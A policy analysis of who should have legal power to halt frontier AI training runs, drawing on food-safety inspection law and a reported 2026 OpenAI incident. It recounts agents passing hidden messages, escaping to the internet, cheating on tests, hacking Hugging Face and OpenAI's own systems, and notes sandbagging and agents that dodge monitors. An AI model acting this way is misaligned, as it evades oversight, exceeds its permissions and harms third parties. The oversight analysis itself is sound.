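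The bill makes an earlier recommendation more specific. In November, Governor Gavin Newsom proposed independent testing through every stage of training and authority for "the state" to order an immediate shutdown (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The announcement does not assign this authority to a particular office. A proposed ballot initiative would give a similar power to a new state commission, which could issue emergency orders against imminent catastrophic harm, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *All Initiatives*. A commission would address the problem of blame less well than a single official would.

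The table compares the four main proposals. Politico's report and Bauer-Kahan's summary give no time limit or reviewer for the last two.

| Proposal | Who finds the danger | Who orders the halt | How long it lasts | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed IVO | Secretary of Commerce | Up to 45 days, then 90 days, renewable | The department, then a federal court after a final order |
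| ARI blueprint | Government examiners | Senior officials in named offices | 72 hours, longer if the government petitions a court | The court that receives the petition |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Developers, through incident reports | Secretary of Homeland Security | Not stated | Not stated |
| ASSURE Act | State-assigned evaluators and developers' reports | California Office of Emergency Services | Not stated | Not stated |

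None of these proposals is law. The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act will lapse if Congress does not pass them before the new Congress sits in January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. A third federal bill, the SAFE AI Act, existed only as an outline in November. Its sponsors promised "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

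The California bill has better prospects, or at least more time. Bauer-Kahan introduced it on the first day of a new session, and Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026) reports that both Newsom and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, support new rules. Becerra has promised quick action on legislation after he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

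### Why leaders might decide better

Inspectors at different companies would tolerate different levels of risk. Because a halt lets competitors catch up, a developer with a cautious inspector could lose its lead for reasons unrelated to its model. A single office could compare cases and apply one standard. The FRONTIER Act encourages this by requiring the Secretary to apply any relevant methods the Secretary has published before issuing a final order. Sending every challenge to one district court would also help keep rulings consistent.

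Even without centralisation, a clear published trigger would lead most inspectors to the same decision. The consistency argument for a single office is stronger when the evidence is ambiguous, because inspectors will disagree and no rule can settle such cases in advance. Even then, a Secretary might decide only one or two cases before leaving office, and the next Secretary might see things differently.

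A developer could also face inconsistent decisions from a federal official and several state officials, each with the power to stop its work. The FRONTIER Act would only partly solve this problem. It would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning outside audits, safety disclosures or incident reports, which would probably rule out California's embedded evaluators, but that list doesn't include emergency shutdowns. If both bills passed, California might still be able to order a halt but lose the evaluators who would tell it when one was needed. ARI and the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act would avoid this by treating federal rules as a minimum and letting states go further.

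Agency leaders can also have information that an inspector lacks. An inspector sees one company, whereas the Under Secretary would receive incident reports from all the frontier developers and updates from all the IVOs. In the OpenAI accident, some of the evidence was at OpenAI and some at Hugging Face. An office that received reports from both might have understood the unexplained traffic sooner, though the FRONTIER Act would probably not have required Hugging Face to report anything, because it is not a frontier developer.

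Intelligence agencies may hold other relevant facts, which is presumably why the AI Kill Switch Act has the Secretary of Homeland Security consult the director of national intelligence. The agencies might know that a foreign government is trying to steal a checkpoint, which would make it more urgent to stop a dangerous model. They could not tell an inspector who lacks a security clearance. A national office could also act against smaller developers that have no IVO, since the Secretary's power under the FRONTIER Act covers every frontier developer.

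These arguments show that agency leaders need the power to halt a run, but most of them give no reason to deny it to inspectors. If secret information makes a run look more dangerous, the Secretary can halt it whatever the inspector thinks. The argument against giving inspectors the power depends on cases where the inspector sees a danger but the Secretary knows why the run should continue. For example, another company may have already explained the same strange test result, or a halt might reveal an investigation. Such cases are possible, but they are a clearer reason to let the Secretary overrule an inspector than to make the inspector wait.

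The need for a sound legal record supports leaving long halts to agency leaders, but it has less bearing on who should be able to order the first few days. Developers can afford excellent lawyers, and a halt that a court quickly overturns may leave the agency reluctant to order another. A department has the staff to write findings, test the evidence and prepare for a hearing, while an inspector acting alone at night does not. But the FRONTIER Act allows for a halt before that work is finished, letting the Secretary issue a provisional order on a preliminary view, with no technical assessment, and make the full case later. An agency could build the same record after an inspector's order, much as Britain's Health and Safety Executive defends its inspectors' notices before a tribunal.

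An agency leader's accountability through elections is harder to replace. Halting a large run could affect investors, national security and relations with other countries. According to Politico, Reuters reported the day before the AI Kill Switch Act appeared that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked American diplomats to counter talk of a "kill switch" on US technology. An inspector has no mandate to weigh those effects against evidence of danger in a run's logs. A Secretary answers to an elected President, and under the FRONTIER Act would have to send each order to four congressional committees within three days. If the Secretary misused the power, Congress could hold hearings and voters could vote against the President's party.

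### Leicht's proposal and the ignored warning

In a 2026 essay, the policy writer Anton Leicht proposes a similar division of labour that would not wait for Congress. Independent evaluators would work permanently inside the laboratories, where they would read internal messages, look through logs and request conversations with executives. They would investigate accidents and report to government, but would have little practical authority of their own. Anything further would require a separate government decision.

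Leicht prefers outside organisations partly because the government lacks enough experts and laboratory staff already know and trust groups such as METR. Leicht also considers embedding too intrusive for officials to do. Evaluators from independent organisations would put some distance between the government's chain of command and the people with deep access to private companies. On this reasoning, giving these evaluators the power to stop a run would defeat much of the purpose, because they would then exercise the state's authority from inside the company.

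Leicht also values the evaluators' independence because they could work for whichever official ends up in charge of AI. Nobody knows who that will be. The White House, the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Commerce Department all have a possible claim, and the two House bills choose different secretaries. This uncertainty is awkward for anyone who wants leaders to decide, since an inspector with an urgent warning needs to know whom to call.

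Leicht would prefer a statute but doubts that Congress would pass one in time. For now, Leicht would accept the White House simply telling laboratories that it wants evaluators admitted. The companies would probably comply to avoid trouble. If a run looked dangerous, the evaluators could phone someone in government who could intervene. Leicht also lists a "red button" among the evaluators' functions without explaining it, but it is best understood as an alarm, since the government must make every further decision.

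A warning is useful only if someone responds to it. Leicht concedes that the arrangement leaves a great deal to the executive and will trouble anyone who distrusts the administration. He also accepts that evaluators may grow too friendly with the companies and that officials will have to oversee the evaluators. If the government already lacks the expertise to monitor the laboratories, it may also struggle to tell a serious warning from a mistaken one.

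A statute would not necessarily ensure that agency leaders act on a warning. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary, but only "for consideration", and the Secretary "may" issue an order. Section 8 sets no deadline for a reply and does not require the Secretary to explain a refusal. By contrast, under the OSHA model, workers can sue if the Secretary of Labor arbitrarily fails to seek a court order.

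A refusal could also escape notice. The bill requires the Secretary to tell Congress about every order and to report twice a year on orders and hearings, but it does not list rejected referrals among the things to report. This weakens the argument from electoral responsibility, because voters and legislators cannot hold an official responsible for ignoring a warning they never hear about. As a partial safeguard, state attorneys general can opt in to receive IVO referrals, apparently including emergency ones, and an attorney general from the opposing party would have strong reason to ask what the Secretary had done.

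The IVO would have some incentive to keep warning. The government must revoke its licence if models it has verified turn out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer failed to carry out. A referral on file would help the IVO show that it had done its job, but would not lead the Secretary to read the referral any sooner.

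Congress could fix much of this while leaving the power with the Secretary. It could require the Secretary to answer in writing within a day or two, have each refusal sent to the same committees that receive the orders, and let the IVO ask a court to compel an answer. An official who had to sign a refusal would probably take the warning more seriously than one who could leave it unanswered. The run would continue until the answer came, and if the Secretary refused, the IVO could not stop it.

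## The case for a short inspector's hold that leaders must confirm

An inspector's hold would stop the run before the Secretary answered and let it resume after perhaps three days unless agency leadership confirmed the halt. The arguments for giving inspectors this power mostly concern the first hours of an emergency, while those for reserving it to agency leaders mostly concern long halts, so a statute that divides the power by duration could give each decision to the person better placed to make it. A mistaken hold would also delay the developer by days instead of months, so the law could let the inspector act on weaker evidence than a long halt would require.

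### A pause switch for a government project

The closest AI proposal appears in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025). It describes a hypothetical project in which the US government has taken over the development of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive tasks. Any member of the project's technical staff, however junior, could halt a training run if they suspected an extreme and imminent risk. They might then have to send the project's compliance and risk-monitoring teams a written justification within an hour. If the threat seemed credible, the case would go to the project's board and a senior official in the executive branch within several more hours. The board would make the final decision on whether to resume the run.

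The order would pass through one intermediary, a senior employee on rotating duty. Hastings-Woodhouse would keep that person away from the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. An embedded inspector must study the model, so for a private developer this precaution would have to apply instead to the official who confirms the hold.

Hastings-Woodhouse also considers the risk that an employee could sabotage the project by stopping it while pretending to worry about safety. Staff could instead submit requests for a quick review, but that might be too slow if a model could slip out of control within hours or minutes. Hastings-Woodhouse calls this possibility speculative but not thoroughly rebutted. The most cautious policy would let anyone stop a run and require senior approval for any pause longer than an hour.

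These employees would work for the government that owned the run. A private developer would want to know how to appeal a pause and what happens if nobody approves a longer one. The proposal's rules conflict on the second point, because a longer pause needs senior approval, but training can't resume until the technical team persuades the board that it is safe.

Other proposals contain some of the missing parts. Rosenbacke and colleagues list a short emergency stop that only an independent body could extend, and ARI would have an official's order lapse after 72 hours unless the government went to court. Combined, these parts form a hold that an outside inspector could use on a private developer's run. American food law has working examples of many of the details.

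### Meat inspectors and plant suspensions

The US Department of Agriculture's Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) stations inspectors inside meat plants. Under its regulations, eCFR's *Rules of Practice* (1999), an inspector who finds a dirty machine or contaminated meat can set the product aside, reject the equipment, or slow or stop the line. The inspector does not have to warn the plant first but must immediately explain why, and the plant can appeal to the inspector's supervisor.

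More severe measures can stop a whole plant. According to FSIS's *Rules of Practice* (2018), a training text for inspectors, the official in charge at the plant can withhold the marks of inspection from some or all of its products. But only the district office or a higher authority can suspend inspection, which means withdrawing the inspectors. A plant cannot legally mark its meat without inspectors, so a full suspension stops all production.

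The division of power therefore depends mainly on a measure's severity and how much of the plant it affects. Suspensions also tend to last longer, but none of these measures lapses automatically, and a stopped line normally stays stopped until the plant corrects the problem. An AI statute could combine limits on scope and duration. For example, an inspector might be able to keep one group of agents off the network until the developer fixed a fault, but hold the whole run for only three days.

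The regulations also let an inspector act when conditions prevent FSIS from determining that a product is sound, such as when the light is too poor to examine it. An AI inspector could likewise hold a training run if the developer switched off the run's monitors or refused to hand over logs. This trigger would suit training runs particularly well because nobody would first have to establish that the model was dangerous, which is often the hardest question.

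Agriculture Department officials can also detain meat for up to twenty days while the government prepares further action, if they are authorised to do so and have reason to believe the meat is adulterated, under the statute reproduced in J. J. Keller's *21 USC 672 Administrative detention*. FSIS's *Quarterly Enforcement Report* records 736 detentions by its enforcement office in fiscal 2024, covering about 5.7 million pounds of meat, poultry and egg products. Field officers evidently use short holds often. But they detain goods already produced, which usually disrupts a business less than stopping production.

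### Detention by the Food and Drug Administration

Under Title 21 of the U.S. Code, a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspector who has reason to believe that food, a drug or a medical device is adulterated or misbranded can order its detention, but a designated official must approve the order first. For food, that official must be at least a district director. The FDA's *Regulatory Procedures Manual* (2021) allows oral approval if there is no time for written approval, but written confirmation must follow as soon as possible.

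A detention lasts up to twenty days, or thirty if the government needs longer to bring a court action. Extending a twenty-day food detention requires a new order and new tags, and the detention ends automatically when its time runs out. An older FDA manual, *Detention Of Devices*, describes the aim as keeping devices that violate the law out of use until the agency has had time to consider what to do. An inspector's hold would have much the same purpose.

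The owner of detained food can appeal, and the agency must decide within five days. If it doesn't, the detention order ends. A division director or someone more senior must hear the appeal. That official takes no part in the original decision and usually comes from outside the division that detained the food. Separate teams of government lawyers advise the official and the division.

In 2011, Congress also lowered the standard of evidence for detaining food. Inspectors once needed credible evidence or information that the food posed a serious threat to health, but now they need only reason to believe that it is adulterated or misbranded. An inspector's hold on a training run could similarly rest on reasonable suspicion, while a longer halt would require findings of fact.

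### Designing the hold

The simplest triggers for a hold are events that both sides can verify, such as an agent reaching the open internet or the developer denying the inspector access. A closed list of such events would be hard to abuse, but it would miss unfamiliar dangers. A general clause for any serious and imminent risk would cover them, but it could let a nervous inspector stop a run over one odd test result. A sensible compromise would let the inspector act alone on listed events and require a second signature under the general clause.

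The second signature guards against an inspector who is mistaken, malicious or deceived by the model. Getting it takes little more than a phone call if an official is on duty all night, but it also lets that official block the hold. The FDA can usually wait for approval because detained goods stay in one place, while agents acting on other machines do not. The law could therefore let the inspector proceed alone after trying to reach the duty official for, say, half an hour.

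Existing time limits range from one hour in Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal to 30 days for food and 45 days for a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act. An inspector's hold has to last long enough for leaders to understand the evidence and hear the developer's reply. Working out whether the model is safe may take much longer, and leaders could confirm the halt to allow time for that.

FDA's deadlines for perishable food are a useful guide because delay is expensive there too. The owner has two days to appeal, and the agency must normally send any seizure recommendation to the Justice Department within four days. Three days is a reasonable starting point for a training run, but the right length depends on how much an idle cluster costs and how likely the danger is to be real. Officials would have to work weekends, since a 72-hour hold that began on Friday evening would lapse on Monday evening.

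A hold doesn't have to leave the chips idle. Federal law lets a manufacturer move an unfinished drug or device that is under detention to finish preparing it for shipment. An inspector could similarly let pretraining continue but forbid the developer to begin reinforcement learning, use the model internally or give it new tools. Hastings-Woodhouse would have the project's board approve each of these steps by a supermajority. Barring the next step hardly delays the developer if investigators finish before the run reaches it. But if agents are already misbehaving during training, only a pause or a narrower restriction on those agents will help.

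The order should also protect evidence. The FDA tags the devices it detains, and no one may use, move, alter or tamper with a tagged device, according to the regulation as reproduced by CustomsMobile. A hold could likewise bar the developer from using or deleting recent checkpoints and logs. Otherwise, engineers could keep working with a copy of the suspect model, and some evidence might disappear before leaders saw it.

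The law would also have to stop inspectors from extending a hold by imposing another on the same facts. It should still allow a new hold later in the same run, because an apparent fix may fail. At one meat plant in Estherville, Iowa, FSIS reinstated a suspension three times between December 2023 and May 2024, and each time it let the plant resume work within three days under agreed conditions. The difficult cases would involve new evidence of an old problem, such as a second test that produced the same strange behaviour. An inspector could send that evidence to leaders but should be able to impose another hold only if it showed that the danger had grown.

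An independent reviewer should then assess every hold in writing, including those that leaders lifted early. As in the Chevron case, the reviewer could judge whether the inspector acted reasonably separately from whether the danger was real. Over time, inspectors would learn from the reviews what evidence is enough to justify a hold. They should not be penalized for honest mistakes.

### If leaders confirm every hold, or ignore them

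Leaders might confirm holds automatically, because an official who lifts the hold on a dangerous model may be blamed for a disaster, while the developer bears most of the cost of a needless halt. A three-day hold could then routinely turn into a stop of several months.

In meat inspection, superiors do overrule inspectors when plants appeal. Inspectors issued 90,529 noncompliance records in fiscal 2024, each documenting a violation, and plants appealed 1,384 of them. When FSIS published its figures, it had granted 426 appeals and denied 609, so plants won about 41 percent of the decided cases. Figures in Food Safety News' *USDA's meat inspections continue at brisk pace* (2025) give a similar share, 39 percent, for the first half of fiscal 2025.

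These appeals are weak evidence about holds, because noncompliance records do not themselves stop anything and plants appealed fewer than two percent of them, presumably the ones they thought they could overturn. Suspensions are more relevant. Once a plant has taken corrective steps, a district manager can let it reopen on agreed conditions while inspectors check that it meets them, and many plants on FSIS's list for the summer of 2024 reopened within a week.

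An AI statute could require the same kind of challenge. Before confirming a hold, leaders would have to hear from the developer and consult technical staff who had no part in imposing it. They would also have to write their own findings instead of adopting the inspector's. If they could let training resume on conditions, such as keeping the agents off the network, they would have less reason to choose a long halt just to be safe.

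Because the hold lapses automatically, a leader who wants a run to continue may be tempted to let three days pass without signing anything. Meat inspection is a cautionary example here too. Food Safety News' *IG report says too many repeat violators in hog slaughter* describes an audit by the Agriculture Department's inspector general covering the three years to 2011. Inspectors wrote 44,128 noncompliance records at hog slaughter plants, but only 28 of the 616 plants faced suspension.

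Many of those violations may have been minor, but the auditors concluded that the agency's enforcement policies did not deter repeat offenders. Inspectors were also at fault, not just their superiors. According to the audit summary quoted in beSpacific's *Inspection and Enforcement Activities At Swine Slaughter Plants* (2013), inspectors at eight of the thirty plants visited did not always examine organs properly or did not act against violations.

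A later case involved the Boar's Head plant in Jarratt, Virginia. Meat+Poultry's *USDA reports Boar's Head plant with inadequate sanitation practices* reports 69 instances of noncompliance there in the year to 2 August 2024 and violations as early as 2022. FSIS suspended inspection on 26 July 2024. The company began a recall that same month, after Maryland's health department found *Listeria*, a dangerous bacterium, in a sample of its products. Inspectors had been documenting problems for two years, but the decision to suspend inspection belonged to their superiors.

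A lapsing hold could produce a similar failure, because the run would resume even if nobody had fixed the fault. Congress could instead keep the run halted until a leader signed a release. But then the leader could keep a developer idle by doing nothing, and the inspector's short hold would become an open-ended order like a mine inspector's. A better rule might depend on what triggered the hold. If a listed event had occurred and the developer had not corrected it, the affected part of the run could stay stopped, as a meat line does. A hold based on ambiguous test results would lapse.

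Congress could also require a signed decision on whether to confirm a hold, as it could require one on an IVO's warning, and make the agency report any hold that lapses without a decision and name the official responsible. Under the FRONTIER Act, a run continues if the Secretary ignores an IVO's warning. An inspector's hold would stop the run for three days even if the Secretary ignored it, and that might be long enough for the developer's engineers to find the fault.

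## How quickly a stop must come

Three days without a response from a Secretary would matter a great deal if agents were breaking into someone's systems, but hardly at all if a model were slowly improving at a dangerous skill. After the first sign of trouble, people need time to notice it, understand it, decide to stop the run, and carry out the stop. Who holds the power to stop a run affects only the time it takes to decide. An inspector on site may also notice and understand trouble sooner than an official in Washington, but that advantage comes from access and doesn't require the power to give orders.

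The argument from speed therefore depends on cases in which someone understood the danger in time and could have stopped the run, but lost the chance while waiting for permission. The best-documented possible case is the accident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026.

### The OpenAI accident, May to July 2026

OpenAI published a technical report in August that dates the main events, some of them to the minute. The first signs came in training runs. On 8 May, an agent that could not complete its task tried to reach the internet and failed. On 12 May, another agent left a message for agents that OpenAI meant to keep separate, and others soon found the messages and added their own. By 26 May, some agents had reached the internet without permission. Around then, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the messages, as well as instances of the unauthorized internet access.

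The next alarms came from evaluations in which OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with some safeguards switched off. On Saturday 27 June, a security monitor raised an alert, which responders traced to agents in one of these tests. They saw that the agents were exchanging messages, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy activity knocked out an internal service, and the next day responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. They took the service offline and rebuilt it, and the tests resumed on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response still did not know that the agents had been communicating, or why it mattered.

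Agents were back on the internet on 8 July. From Saturday 11 July to Monday 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Perez recounts that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a worried customer to ask whether its own data was safe.

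On Sunday 19 July, at 12:03 UTC, another alert led OpenAI's responders to agents that were attacking the company's own systems. The responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. OpenAI compared evidence with Hugging Face and concluded on 20 July, a week after the intrusion had ended, that its agents had probably been the intruders.

Shutting everything down took even longer. OpenAI reported that all work with the family of models involved had stopped by 23 July, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model chiefly responsible. It then found one more checkpoint from the family still in use and shut it down on 29 July. Some of this time may have been spent deliberating, but the sequence suggests that a company may not be able to halt a model everywhere as soon as it decides to.

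Outsiders have examined only part of this history. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work on site at OpenAI for METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group. OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). About 1,200 agents used the message system that week. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation, which has the same title as the full account, reports that the agents found a general way to cheat on their test within four hours.

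The account of May and June therefore rests mainly on OpenAI's word, though it is unflattering to the company. Sabin (2026) summed it up in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* as a series of warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

### When an inspector could have acted

In early May, an inspector would have had to spot one failed connection and one odd message in the records of an enormous run. The first realistic date for a stop is 26 May, when agents reached the internet without permission and OpenAI staff saw some of it happen. A statute could list this sort of event as a trigger, but the inspector would still have needed to know whether the run was allowed internet access, because OpenAI had deliberately given at least one training run access to the web that month.

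An inspector who learned of the breach could have ordered the agents off the network that afternoon. An agency head could have taken a week to give the same order and still acted more than five weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion. There was plenty of time to decide, but no one at OpenAI thought the traffic was a reason to stop.

Besides closing a gap in security, a halt in May might have kept the model chiefly responsible for the intrusion from learning to leave messages. OpenAI trained that model while agents could still exchange messages and reach the internet. The company rebuilt the service in July, and within days agents running the model found a new way to leave messages. The timing alone does not prove that the model learned the habit during that training.

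An inspector's power would have mattered more on 27 June. OpenAI's staff had noticed the activity, understood part of it and decided to let the test continue. An inspector who disagreed could have overruled them immediately, but agency leaders also had two weeks in which to overrule them. Stopping the test required a decision-maker with a different view of the risk, and acting quickly offered no particular advantage.

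Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that a United Nations panel treated the accident mainly as a failure to align the models rather than a failure of corporate oversight. Whatever caused the agents' behavior, the June decision supports the view that poor corporate oversight is why nobody stopped them sooner.

The June alert also shows a gap in any law that covers only training runs. The agents were taking a test, so an inspector with power only over training could only have complained. To be useful, the power to stop training would also have to cover evaluations of the same models and the decision to restart them. Nothing forced OpenAI to resume its tests on 7 July, and a rule requiring outside consent before a restart would have given either an inspector or an agency as much time as they needed.

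From 8 to 13 July, nobody at OpenAI could stop the intrusion because nobody there had noticed it. The company has since expanded its use of automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning and actions. It calculates that these would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. A day's warning would have given an inspector, or an agency with someone on duty, ample time to act. An IVO that took the full 72 hours the FRONTIER Act allows for a referral would have been too late.

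A delay of hours mattered on 19 July. In the five and a half hours between the alert and the first stops, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including keys to other systems, and took full control of one of OpenAI's own machines. But the decision belonged to the company's responders, who needed no permission from Washington. They probably spent most of that time working out what the alert meant.

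OpenAI has since changed its rule for such cases. When a serious alert brings in the safety, security and research teams, they are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule works much like Toyota's cord. If a developer reliably followed it, an outside inspector could do little to make stops faster, but would still be useful when staff dismissed an alert too readily, as the on-call staff arguably did in June.

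The accident thus offers no clear example of a stop that came too late because someone was waiting for a senior official. But it is a single case, and no official had the power to order a stop. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the United Nations brief that Tucker and colleagues object to, cautions that stopping these agents does not show that people will keep control of more capable ones. The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), adds that agents may become harder to monitor and better at hiding what they do. If so, people would notice trouble later and have less time to decide.

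### What a wider set of incidents can show

In Perez's much broader study of AI incidents, nobody stopped the system in about 80 percent of cases, and somebody did in the remaining 240 or so. When the system was an AI agent, people mostly lacked the technical means to stop it, so a quicker order would seldom have helped in those cases.

Perez would therefore require companies to maintain the ability to stop an agent at every point where a halt is possible. Congress imposed a similar requirement on railroads in 1893, when it made them fit continuous brakes so that the engineer could control the speed of the whole train.

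The figures are less useful for measuring delay. A collection of harmful incidents will seldom include stops that came early enough to prevent any harm, so the 80 percent figure probably exaggerates how often people fail to stop a system in time. The coding also depends on guesses, often from brief reports, about what somebody could have done. Perez had two language models code the reports, which guards against the quirks of either one, but both could misread a vague report in the same way. The figures separate missing authority from missing equipment, but they don't show how often someone who had both took too long to decide.

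### Two o'clock on a Saturday morning

In a hypothetical case that isolates the time lost in deciding, an inspector reading a training run's logs at 02:00 on a Saturday sees agents reaching external systems without permission. A weekend alert is plausible, since the three alerts that OpenAI's responders investigated in June and July all came at weekends.

The agents in the July intrusion took less than 13 hours to get from running commands on a single Hugging Face machine to administrator-level access across several of its clusters. At that pace, agents that began at 02:00 would have similar control of their target by 15:00.

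If the developer's engineers agree to stop, the run ends within minutes and who holds the legal power doesn't matter. The table shows what happens under each design if they hesitate, perhaps because they think the traffic belongs to an authorised exercise. It assumes that operators need 20 minutes to cut off the agents and stop the chips, and that a hold lasts three days.

| Time | Inspector decides | Agency leaders decide | Inspector's hold |
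|---|---|---|---|
| Saturday 02:20 | Inspector orders a halt | Inspector phones the agency's duty official | Inspector orders a hold |
| 02:40 | The run stops | The agents continue | The run stops |
| 03:30 | Inspector and engineers examine the logs | Duty official reaches the Secretary | Duty official learns of the hold |
| 05:00 | The halt continues | Secretary signs an order, and the run stops by 05:20 | The hold continues |
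| 15:00 | The halt continues | If nobody answered the phone, the agents may control the outside systems | The hold continues |
| Monday 09:00 | Developer prepares an appeal | An agency with no weekend cover hears the message | Leaders hear from the developer and technical staff |
| Tuesday 02:20 | The halt continues until the inspector lifts it or an appeal succeeds | Any order the Secretary has signed continues | The hold lapses unless leaders have confirmed it |

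Waiting for the Secretary takes 2 hours and 40 minutes if everyone answers the phone. That might be tolerable, since it is about a fifth of the time the July agents needed. If the message waits until Monday, the delay is more than two days and the order comes long after the damage.

An agency could close most of the gap without giving inspectors any power if it kept a senior official on duty every night with authority to sign a short order. The run might then stop by 03:00. But the FRONTIER Act appears to require the Secretary to decide personally, so much of the Saturday problem would come from allowing only one person to sign.

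The inspector's permanent power and the inspector's hold produce the same result until Tuesday morning. The need for speed is a reason to let an inspector start a halt, but not to let the inspector decide how long it lasts. If the evidence were ambiguous and the inspector had to spend half an hour getting a second signature, the hold would begin at about 02:50, still well before the Secretary's order.

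Under any of the three designs, halting the run would not remove programs the agents had already left on other people's machines or cancel passwords they had copied. Someone would have to warn the owners of the affected systems, and an agency may be better placed to do that than an inspector inside one company.

### How fast leaders act

The 2019 grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX is a well-known example of how quickly senior officials stop something dangerous. On Sunday 10 March, a 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, less than five months after another had crashed off Indonesia. The two crashes killed 346 people, which Rosenbacke and colleagues cite as a lesson in the danger of letting a manufacturer check its own work. China grounded the aircraft the next day, and the European Union followed on 12 March. That evening, the head of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) said that the agency's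 review gave no basis for a grounding. By 13 March, satellite tracking data and evidence from the wreckage had shown similarities between the two flights, and the FAA grounded the aircraft that day, hours after Canada did.

The United States took three days to ground the Boeing 737 MAX, as long as an inspector's hold might last. The FAA could have signed an order within hours, but it wanted evidence that the crashes might share a cause. Chinese officials, who were also senior, acted in about a day on less evidence. The FAA was slower mainly because it required more evidence, and an FAA inspector bound by the same standard would have waited just as long.

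Rank probably had something to do with it. An official who must defend a grounding to airlines, a manufacturer and the White House has good reason to ask for more evidence than an inspector would. A statute can counter this by requiring only reasonable suspicion for a short stop, whoever orders it.

No 737 MAX crashed during those three days. The harmful delay had come earlier, after the Indonesian crash, when the FAA ordered changes to the flight manual but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on its software. In December 2018, the agency estimated that about fifteen more fatal crashes could occur over the life of the fleet without a fix. The two crashes were more than four months apart, so officials had ample time to decide, but they underestimated how soon the second would come.

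Leaders can also move quickly. The export-control directive of June 2026 reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down its models. That is evidence of how fast a company must comply once officials have decided, but not of how long officials need to decide.

### Slow dangers and faster research

Many dangers in a training run would develop gradually over months. A model's skill at finding software flaws might rise a little with each checkpoint, or the model might gradually become better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. No single night's results would justify an alarm. If the evidence takes six weeks to become persuasive, it hardly matters whether the decision to stop then takes an hour or three days.

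An inspector who sees the results every day might become used to them. A central office's wider view would help, since no single organisation sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern, as the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI points out.

When a danger develops slowly, the main risk is that everyone keeps waiting for one more result. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that each laboratory publish in advance which checks it must complete before its next major step. A run that reached that point with unfinished checks would pause. Agency leaders could manage such a rule as easily as inspectors could, because everyone would know roughly when the decision was due.

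Faster AI research would strain this arrangement. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that laboratories publish how long each new model takes to build and how long independent experts take to check it. They worry about "review debt", which accumulates when a company starts on its next model before anyone has resolved the questions about the last. At OpenAI, about two months passed between the first signs of trouble and an understanding of what they meant. An inquiry of that length could still affect a twelve-week training run, but if AI-driven research cut the same run to six weeks, the run would end before the inquiry did.

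The same progress could also shorten some delays. OpenAI's monitoring system is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and better models might help investigators understand it in hours instead of weeks. A Secretary would still need time to wake up, read the evidence and consult colleagues. The decision would then take up a larger share of the total delay, which strengthens the case for letting someone closer to the run impose a short hold.

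However, the inspector would also be too slow if agents were fast enough. If agents could do in ten minutes what took 13 hours in July, an order at 02:20 would come after the damage. Stock exchanges faced a similar problem when prices began to move faster than people could think, and they now stop trading automatically at preset levels. OpenAI is building a comparable system that would end an evaluation if the staff it alerts do not respond quickly.

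If a run stopped automatically, agency leaders could take their time deciding whether to restart it. But an automatic stop would work only for dangers that somebody had foreseen, and agents that understood the trigger might learn to stay just below it. An inspector who noticed this would still need a way to stop the run on suspicion.

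## Whether an inspector can judge a training run as well as the engineers

Letting an inspector stop a run on suspicion makes sense only if the inspector's suspicions are right often enough. The engineers designed the run and know which oddities are normal, so they will usually understand a strange result better than an outsider. Their advantage is greatest in judging whether the run is working, and much smaller in judging whether the model is dangerous, which nobody yet knows how to measure well.

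### What an inspector would look at

The basic record of pretraining is the loss curve. Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text, so it falls as the model learns. Engineers watch the curve because a sudden rise often points to corrupted data or a failing chip. A steady fall shows that the model is improving overall, but not whether it is improving at a particular skill, such as writing poetry or breaking into computers. In reinforcement learning, engineers also follow the grader's scores. A sudden jump in these scores may mean that the model has learned a skill or that it has found a way to cheat, and an inspector would have to read samples of its work to tell which.

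Capability tests on checkpoints are more direct. Testers give the unfinished model a task, such as breaking into a practice network, and record how far it gets. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found that letting agents use more computing power changes their measured capability, so a low score may only mean that the testers stopped too soon. The model may also have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. High scores can mislead too, since AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Even so, such tests are better at justifying a stop than at showing that a run can safely continue, because a genuine break-in proves that the model is capable of one, while a failure is much weaker evidence that it isn't.

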